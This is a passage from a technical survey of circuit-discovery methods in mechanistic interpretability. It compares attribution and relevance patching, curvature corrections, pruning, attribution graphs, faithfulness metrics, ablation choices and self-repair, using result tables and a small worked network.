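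It makes the same mistake, predicting an effect of −2 for h1 when the true effect is +1. When each edge is scored separately, h1 → k1 correctly gets −2, but h1 → k2 gets 0 instead of +3.

Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, apply the approximation to edges and prune those with the lowest scores. They report better results than all existing methods, including ACDC. A poor approximation can therefore still help find circuits if it ranks most of the important edges highly.

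In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identify two reasons attribution patching misses important components. The patch can move a component into a region where the model responds differently, as with k2, or effects of opposite sign can cancel. They modify the method to reduce both problems and estimate the probability that important components remain undetected. They recommend using attribution patching as a first filter, then checking the components that pass with activation patching. This check catches false alarms, but it misses important components that attribution patching scores near zero, because those are never tested.

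### Relevance patching

Relevance patching replaces the gradient with a quantity from layer-wise relevance propagation. Jafari and colleagues, who include both Khakzar and Nanda, write the relevance of a component as its activation times a propagation coefficient ρ, and put that coefficient where the gradient was:

ĉ(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ρ_n

The method still requires two forward passes and one backward pass. If n(x′) is zero, the estimate is the component's ordinary relevance with its sign reversed.

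The method depends on the rules that determine ρ. The experiments used the basic proportional rule for weighted sums, and special rules for normalisation layers, smooth activation functions and, in models that have them, gates. The paper also lists a rule that treats attention weights as constant, but reports that none of the experiments used a special rule for attention.

Jafari and colleagues tested both approximations on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, using eight models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They measured how closely each approximation agreed with activation patching by Pearson correlation, where 1 means that the estimates rise and fall exactly in line with the true effects. Each cell of the table gives the correlation for attribution patching first and relevance patching second.

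| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
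| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

Relevance patching did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956, but gains for MLP outputs and the residual stream were large in nearly every model. For attention outputs, six of the eight models showed a gain of about 0.03 or less, or a slight loss, as expected if attention got no rule of its own. The correlations for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, were mediocre even after the improvement. A high correlation also doesn't guarantee accurate values, since estimates that were all half the true size would still have a correlation of 1.

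### What the special rules fix

Nanda attributed the failures in the residual stream to its large activations and to the normalisation layers, where the gradient barely reflects changes in a vector's length. Holding these layers' divisor constant removes the normalisation problem, but is accurate only if the patch barely changes the divisor.

Relevance patching uses a different rule for smooth activation functions such as GELU, which outputs z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) rises gradually from 0 to 1. It replaces the gradient, which is the slope of the GELU curve at the current z, with Φ(z), which is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point on the curve. Φ(z) therefore better estimates the effect of a patch that moves z most of the way to zero.

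Neither slope reflects how the neuron's output changes when a patch moves its sum across zero. Suppose k2 in the small network used GELU. Its sum at x = (2, 1, 1) is still −1, where Φ is about 0.16 and the gradient is about −0.08. Patching h1 now raises the output by 1.15. Attribution patching predicts a change of −2.33 and relevance patching predicts −1.37, so the special rule reduces the error but still gives the wrong sign. With ReLU, both slopes at −1 are zero, and both methods predict −2.

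### Circuits of learned features

Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to find circuits made of learned features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as the sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature and tends to be easier to interpret than a neuron. Marks and colleagues had built such circuits by estimating each feature's effect with integrated gradients.

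The task was subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Jafari and colleagues scored features on 300 sentences, kept those above a threshold, and tested the circuit on 100 new ones. They measured its faithfulness as

( L(C) − L(∅) ) / ( L(M) − L(∅) )

L(C) is the measure with only the circuit active, L(M) is the measure for the full model, and L(∅) is the measure with every component set to its mean. A circuit that does everything the model does scores 1. About 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

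The comparison makes the features look somewhat better than they are, because the 100 features do not cover the whole path from the words to the verb. An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly, so these circuits also contain error nodes that carry whatever it missed. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely hurt the model's performance, so an important part of the computation is in nodes that nobody can interpret. The evaluation also left out the first third of each circuit, because early components respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences.

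Relevance patching produced circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, which took ten steps. For neuron circuits, it did somewhat better.

### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion. Let M(a) be the measure as a function of the patched activation a, and let δ be the change that the patch makes to it. Then

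M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

The first term is attribution patching. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Building H would take far too much computation, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly.

They found that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, and little from the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Corrections based on local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

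The second-order estimate can overshoot for large patches. Dividing the patch into K equal steps and applying the correction at each step remedies this, shrinking the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
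|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |

The correction works very well in the first two rows. For Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubles the error. For factual recall, even five steps leave an error of 40%, and integrated gradients with ten steps does no better. Zhang and Wang leave relevance patching out of the comparison because it scores components of a different size, so it isn't clear whether it is better or worse than the correction.

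The second-order term can also flag unreliable estimates. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, although only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, correcting only the components flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component, with 28% of the computation. One head in layer 4, known to detect repeated words, ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The score flagged this head, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

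The theory assumes that the model's output varies smoothly with the activation. This holds for GELU but not at the kink of a ReLU, and the small network shows how much that matters. These are the estimates for patching h1 from 2 to 0:

| Method | k2 with ReLU | k2 with GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching (true effect) | +1 | +1.15 |
| Attribution patching | −2 | −2.33 |
| Relevance patching | −2 | −1.37 |
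| Second-order, one step | −2 | −0.40 |
| Second-order, five steps | +0.4 | +1.17 |

With GELU, the reliability score is 0.83, a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable, and taking five steps gives a result very close to the true value. With ReLU, the second derivative at the starting point is zero, so the score is also zero, which indicates perfect reliability even though the estimate has the wrong sign. Taking several steps still helps because the later ones start after k2 has become active.

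A newer method, Guided-AP, learns the typical errors of attribution patching from a few exact measurements and uses them to correct the other estimates.

### Pruning language models by relevance

In their 2025 work on language models, Hatefi and colleagues remove individual weights instead of patching activations. They compute the relevance of every weight on a set of reference texts and average it:

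R̄_w = (1/n) · Σ_i R_w(x_i)

The method then sets the weights with the lowest average relevance to zero. The result depends on the reference texts. With general text, the method compresses the model. With prompts for one task, it removes weights while performance on the task stays above a threshold, and the remaining weights form a circuit. To correct an unwanted behaviour, such as toxic replies, it computes relevance on both general and toxic examples and removes the weights that matter for the toxic ones but not the general ones.

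Hatefi and colleagues call these circuits input-independent, because a removed weight is gone for every prompt and word position. They consider this an advantage over circuits tied to the activations of particular examples, which they find hard to generalise. But it is a drawback for explaining a single output, because the circuit contains weights that only some prompts use.

The average can also mislead, at least if the scores keep their signs as in the formula. When the same calculation is applied to neurons, the first hidden layer of the small network has relevances (2, 1, 0) on the input (2, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 3) on the input (1, 1, 1), which average to (0.5, 1, 1.5). The method would prune h1 first and h3 last, although removing h3 changes the output least of the three neurons. Removing h3 changes the output by 1 on only one of the inputs, while removing h1 changes it by 1 on both.

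### Attribution first, pruning second

Edge pruning searches for a circuit by optimising a mask over all edges, much as distillation guided routing optimises its gates for one image. It can detect edges that matter only in combination, but it is slow. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* first uses edge attribution patching with a generous threshold to discard clearly unimportant edges, then runs edge pruning on the rest. The table shows the results for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed. Accuracy means agreement with the circuit found by hand.

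| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 s |
| Edge pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 s |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 s |

The hybrid takes 46% less time than edge pruning and is only slightly less accurate. Attribution patching alone is less accurate than either but several hundred times faster, so whether the slower methods are worth using depends on the model and on how many circuits are needed.

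The slower search helps retain the S-inhibition heads. These heads affect the output only by restraining the name movers, so each gets a low score on its own, and attribution patching discards some of them when it removes most edges. The hybrid kept all four that the paper names. These results cover one task and one small model, and the threshold was not tuned.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* returns to masks over nodes and trains them simultaneously at several levels, from whole blocks down to single neurons. It is one of the recent circuit-finding methods closest to pruning a pathway.

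### Attribution graphs from words to output

Most of these methods produce a list of internal parts. *Circuit Tracing* links the parts to the words of a single prompt, so it combines pathway research's focus on inputs with circuit research's focus on what the parts compute.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a set of learned features that approximates the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the 18-layer model in the study, the largest transcoder had 10 million features. When this transcoder replaced the MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

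That is too inaccurate to explain individual outputs, so for each prompt the researchers add the transcoder's errors back as fixed quantities. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. The altered model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. As with a frozen pathway, this match doesn't show that both models work the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers changed feature activity and compared the effects in the original model with those predicted from the graph. The results were generally consistent, with some deviations.

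The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

An edge's value is the source's activation times its total weight on the target through all the direct linear routes between them. The values of the edges into a feature add up to the feature's total before the threshold is applied. In the small network, k1 would have incoming edges of 2 from h1 and 1 from h2. Relevance propagation calculates its shares from these same quantities.

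For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs from features for the word, through features for saying its first letter in the right position, to features for saying "DAG". Other features represent being in the middle of an acronym. A heatmap over the same words would show that "Digital" mattered, but not that the model used its initial.

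The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out because the attention patterns are frozen. The graph can also miss suppression, since only active features become nodes. For x = (2, 1, 1), a graph of the small network would have no node for k2, so it would not show that h1 was suppressing k2.

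Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says that attribution graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model takes to produce an output. According to Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs, researchers from organisations including EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have since replicated and extended the work.

### Pruning the graphs

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. The pruning step in *Circuit Tracing* keeps the nodes and edges with the most direct and indirect influence on the output. With the default settings, it removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, too many to read all at once.

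Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, set a stricter limit and keep only K feature occurrences per prompt, where an occurrence is one feature at one token position. They score each occurrence by attribution patching, summed over all the places in the model to which the feature writes:

S(f, t) = Σ_s ( Δa_f(t) · W_f,s ) · ∇_s L

Δa_f(t) is the difference in feature f's activation at position t between the two prompts, W_f,s is what the feature writes at place s per unit of activation, and ∇_s L is the gradient of L at s.

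Such a score treats each feature separately. A second version therefore takes the features near the cut-off and tests them in pairs with features already selected:

synergy(b, c) = M(b and c) − M(b) − M(c)

M is how much of the behaviour the features restore. If two features together restore more than the sum of what each restores alone, the borderline feature moves up in the ranking.

Chen and colleagues compared both versions with relevance patching adapted to the same features on indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B. Lower KL divergence is better.

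| Method | KL divergence, K = 50 | KL divergence, K = 200 | Faithfulness, K = 50 | Faithfulness, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Attribution score | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| With synergy | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Testing pairs helps when K is small, but the methods are nearly equal when K is 400 or more. Relevance patching has no advantage over the plain gradient here, so its lead in the tests by Jafari and colleagues may not extend to transcoder features. The results vary widely across prompts, with standard deviations of about 0.6 for the KL divergence at K = 50.

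A hundred well-chosen occurrences match the output about as closely as 4,000 chosen at random from the active ones. But 200 occurrences still recover less than half of the model's preference for the right name. A graph small enough to read can therefore miss most of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Chen and colleagues also tried patching features one at a time, as ACDC does with edges. This was competitive at K = 50 but hardly improved as K grew. On average, only about 255 features in Llama-3.2-1B and 185 in Gemma-2-2B had any effect when patched alone, because other features compensated for the change. The remaining features could not be ranked, so their selection was more or less random.

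## What removing or keeping a pathway shows

Ablation tests on a pathway can support three claims. The pathway is sufficient if the network gives the same output with only the pathway left working. It is necessary if the output disappears when only the pathway is ablated. The network used the pathway if those neurons produced the output in the original, unablated run. An explanation of a prediction needs the third claim, but most tests measure only the first two.

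### Faithfulness and completeness

Write M for the whole model, C for the subnetwork, and F for the behaviour that researchers measure, such as the logit difference between two names. F(C) is the value with everything outside C ablated, and F(M∖C) is the value with C itself ablated. Then

C is sufficient if F(C) ≈ F(M)

C is necessary if F(M∖C) is far from F(M)

Faithfulness scores usually measure sufficiency. For indirect object identification, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, use

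faithfulness = 100 × F(C) / F(M)

A negative score means the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one. A score above 100 is also a mismatch, because the circuit then favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

The small network with input x = (2, 1, 1) shows why these tests don't establish what the network used. The table compares the pathway that produced the output with the misleading set that pruning finds. All removals use zeroing.

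| Test | {h1, h2, k1} | {h3, k2} |
|---|---|---|
| Output with only these neurons working | 3 | 3 |
| Output with only these neurons zeroed | 3 | 3 |
| Activations compared with the original run | unchanged | k2 rises from 0 to 3 |

Both sets are sufficient and neither is necessary, so the two tests give the same results for both. Comparing activations with the original run distinguishes them. This check takes little compute, but it only detects neurons that the ablation activated. The first set would still pass if h3 were added, although h3 contributed nothing.

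Kevin Wang and colleagues, who found the indirect-object circuit by hand, also asked for completeness. Removing any part K of the circuit should have the same result in the circuit as in the full model:

F(C∖K) ≈ F(M∖K) for every K inside C

The pathway {h1, h2, k1} meets this condition for h2 and k1. Removing h2 gives 2 in both the pathway and the full network, and removing k1 gives 0 in both. The pathway fails for h1, because removing h1 gives 1 in the pathway but 4 in the full network. To pass, it would have to include h3 and k2. A complete circuit therefore contains the parts that would take over after damage. Including them helps predict how the model responds to damage, but the circuit then contains more than the parts that produced the one output.

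Other researchers use "complete" more loosely. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calls a circuit complete if the rest of the model does no better than guessing, which is the same as the necessity test.

A circuit can also be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani ablated circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, and found that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy about as much as ablating another task's circuit. Even unrelated tasks had circuits that shared most of their components. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific to their task, but varied much more between prompts. A large drop in accuracy may therefore only mean that the circuit contains parts the model needs for almost everything, in which case the drop is weak evidence of which words mattered.

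### The choice of ablation is part of the question

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. The studies differed in the size of the pieces they ablated, the values they substituted, the word positions they ablated, and whether they ablated whole components or single connections.

The hand-found circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how the rest of the network is ablated. Kevin Wang and colleagues reported 87% after replacing each head outside the circuit with its average over prompts that contain three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". In a later rescoring, ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With the word positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, even though this version best represents the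 original hypothesis. Using activations from single prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every word position. Some combinations gave scores below zero.

Even the order of averaging and dividing changed the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 100%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave clearly higher scores in the real data.

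Running the original prompt and overwriting everything outside the circuit isolates the circuit better than running the contrasting prompt and restoring only the circuit's components. In the second test, information from the original prompt can leave the circuit through connections outside it.

Different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from known instructions, so the correct circuit was known. At each position in a text, it outputs the share of characters so far that are an "x". One of its connections carries only the position. Replacing that connection's value with its value from another text doesn't change the position, so a circuit found by this kind of patching can leave the connection out, but a circuit found by zeroing has to include it because zeroing removes the position.

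Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits by patching but compared the results with a reference circuit based on zeroing, and all three search methods they tested seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both, all three methods recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

For the same reason, a circuit gives only limited evidence about which words matter. With mean ablation over similar prompts, everything the prompts have in common still reaches the later layers. Such a test can show which name mattered, but not whether "gave" or "to" mattered, even if the model wouldn't have produced a name at all without them. Researchers who make a claim about input features therefore have to state which reference prompts they used.

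The ablation also affects whether repeated searches find the same circuit. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on GPT-2 several times, changing only the order in which it visited the attention heads within each layer.

| Ablation | Average edges per circuit | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.75% |
| Zeroing | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.50% |

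Patching produced circuits that were smaller, slightly more accurate and much more alike than those produced by zeroing. Zeroing destroys information that patching leaves intact, so the circuit has to do more of the computation, and there may be more ways to do it. The comparison covers one task and one threshold.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Zeroing {h1, h2, k1} left the output at 3 only because k2 became active. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a distinction from causal inference that helps with such cases, between the total and direct effects of an ablation. The total effect is the change in the output when the rest of the network can react, and the direct effect is the change when all other components keep their original values.

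For {h1, h2, k1}, the total effect is 0 but the direct effect is −3. For {h3, k2}, both effects are 0. Unlike the sufficiency and necessity tests, the direct effect therefore identifies the pathway that produced the output.

McGrath and colleagues measured both effects in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects, since removing a layer can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts the total effects were smaller. In two examples, ablating an attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the score of the model's answer. At the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the rest of the network restored about 70% of the answer's lost score.

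Part of this recovery comes from some late MLP blocks, not from backup components. These blocks lower the score of the model's top answer, and they lower it less when the layer promoting that answer is removed. Suppose a layer adds 5 to the score and a later block subtracts 3 in response. Ablating the layer removes both contributions, so its direct effect is −5 and its total effect is −2. Both numbers are correct, so anyone reporting the layer's importance has to specify which one they are using.

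The ability to compensate for damage seems wasteful in a network that will never be damaged. Kevin Wang and colleagues had suspected that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, but McGrath and colleagues found it in a model trained without dropout.

Later work suggests that some of the mechanism is part of normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, but layers further apart did not. The average cosine similarity between neighbours was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. The pattern developed during training, and interventions showed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous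 layer's contribution. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove part of the correction that normally follows it.

GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern. Much of the research on circuits uses GPT-2, so what that research found about compensation may not apply to newer models.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text instead of prompts for one task. They define

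self-repair = change in the correct word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied a lot from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

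A nontrivial part of the effect, possibly 30%, came from the final normalisation layer. This layer divides by the size of the residual stream, which usually shrinks when a head is removed, so the other components' contributions are scaled up. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 90.66% of the words where the head mattered most under patching, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zeroing. How much a network seems to compensate therefore also depends on the ablation method.

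McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so ablation still provides some information. A large total effect is good evidence that something depended on the component, but a small effect is only weak evidence that nothing did.

Compensation can also change which input features seem important. When h1 is set to zero, the output of the small network is x2 + 3 · x3, so a map computed after this ablation would highlight x3, even though x3 made no difference in the original run. Freezing neurons, as Khakzar and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

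### Different subnetworks with the same behaviour

The small network has two non-overlapping sets that each give the right output, and larger networks can have far more. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a network of its own, and 85 made no mistakes. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these 85 circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 45,543 interpretations that fitted the circuits' activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

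The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Keeping only the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but adding functions beyond four didn't reduce it further.

Exclusive-or has only four inputs, so matching it perfectly is a fairly easy test. Méloux and colleagues therefore also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

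Chen and colleagues searched for circuits in language models, penalizing each new search for reusing edges found before. In GPT-2, they found two subnetworks for indirect object identification, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each chose the right name every time when all other edges were zeroed. The model scored 46.2% without the first subnetwork and 45.8% without the second, while guessing would give 50%. The two shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either, while random selections of the same sizes would share about 46. The researchers found similar pairs for eight other tasks.

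Chen and colleagues' tests don't establish their conclusion that several mechanisms for the task are active side by side in normal operation. They ran each subnetwork with everything else set to zero, and the search had chosen its edges to work under that condition. The set {h3, k2} passes the same kind of test.

The scores for the rest of the model are also inconclusive. The second subnetwork is perfectly accurate by itself, and removing the first leaves 93% of its edges in place, yet accuracy falls to near chance. Either the 96 edges the two subnetworks share are crucial, or some of the remaining edges disrupt the second subnetwork.

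The subnetworks also have more in common than the small overlap suggests. The same 11 edges appeared in the subnetworks from all 20 searches, whereas 20 random sets of edges as large as those subnetworks would almost certainly share none. Keeping only those 11 edges gave over 90% accuracy. Keeping only three of them, which form a chain from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, gave 86.7%.

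This chain may solve the task by counting names. Kevin Wang and colleagues had classified its head, head 7 in layer 10, as one that lowers the scores of names. With all other edges at zero, nothing directs the head's attention, so it presumably weights all the words equally. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, so lowering a name's score for each occurrence would leave the right name ahead. This is a guess based on the wiring, but if it is correct, the chain's accuracy is little evidence of how the full model solves the task.

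In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Testing the edges one at a time would therefore have made all three seem unimportant. Chen and colleagues also searched separately on prompts that mention the right name first and prompts that mention it second, and in both cases found circuits that worked well without any of the three edges.

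Sometimes a network uses several pathways at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work on Llama-2 7B in which parallel, interchangeable pathways all write the answer during step-by-step reasoning. The correct explanation is then a list of those pathways. A list of every pathway that passes a sufficiency test could be much longer, because it would also include pathways the network never used.

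Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict and control the model's behaviour, so having several explanations is harmless. This reply works for someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, but not for someone who wants to know why it gave a particular answer.

Claims about input features can be more reliable than claims about circuits. Exclusive-or depends on both inputs, so each of the 85 perfect circuits must use both, even though the circuits differ internally. They agree on the features because Méloux and colleagues tested them on every possible input. Circuits that explain the output on only a single input may use different features. For example, {h1, h2, k1} uses x1 and x2, while {h3, k2} uses x3.

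Changing the input slightly can show which is right. If x2 rises from 1 to 2, the full network and {h1, h2, k1} both give 4, but {h3, k2} still gives 3. The equivalent test for a language model is to change words in the prompt and check whether the subnetwork's output changes in the same way as the full model's.

### Averages and single prompts

A circuit can match the model on average and still differ from it on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that the hand-found circuit's faithfulness scores had an interquartile range of up to 50 percentage points. A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model's outputs for the two names were nearly equal and the formula divides by their difference. The circuit also did consistently better on prompts that mention the wrong name first. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst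 cases as well as the average.

The prompts used for the search matter too. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used edge attribution patching to find GPT-2 circuits on one form of the indirect-object prompt, kept 5% of the edges, and tested the circuits on that form and others. The circuit found on prompts with the right name first had a faithfulness of −0.12 on those prompts but 0.20 on prompts with the wrong name first. The circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts scored 0.07 on them, while one found on prompts with filler scored 0.33 on the same ordinary prompts. All of these scores are far below 1, so part of the inconsistency may reflect poor circuits.

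When Chen and colleagues changed only the names in the prompts, edge attribution patching selected different circuits. They count this against the method because the names do not affect the task. That is a fair objection to a claim about the task, but the change is not necessarily an error when the claim is about one prompt, because the network could process different names through partly different pathways. Patching the edges that differ would help show whether they matter or only reflect noise in the scores.

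The number of alternatives may also depend on the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the group of neurons that a typical study would report for a question, in pre-trained models from three families. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Explanations of confident answers may therefore be more reliable than explanations of borderline decisions.

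### Making the tests harder to pass

A shared benchmark leaves researchers less freedom to choose a test that favours their method. Mueller and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare methods on the same models and tasks, and found that attribution and mask optimisation were best at locating circuits. Chen and colleagues object that it gives circuits higher scores for performing well with few components, as if there were one smallest mechanism to find. Like the pruning objective, such a score would rank {h3, k2} above {h1, h2, k1} in the small network. The benchmark is useful for choosing a method that finds small, sufficient circuits, but it doesn't show which method finds the parts the model used.

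A more demanding target can reduce the number of circuits that meet it. Chen and colleagues ran edge pruning with two objectives. When the circuit only had to choose the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. On a task about completing Python documentation, the figures were 10.9% and 34.4%. The researchers attribute the higher overlap to edges that preserve the rest of the output and have little to do with the task. That may be true, but someone explaining a whole prediction would want to include those edges.

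Gao and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models with most weights set to zero, so that each neuron has few connections and the circuits are small enough to test by mean ablation. Fewer connections should also leave fewer alternative routes, although a small circuit isn't necessarily the only one. This approach can't explain the output of a model already trained in the usual way.
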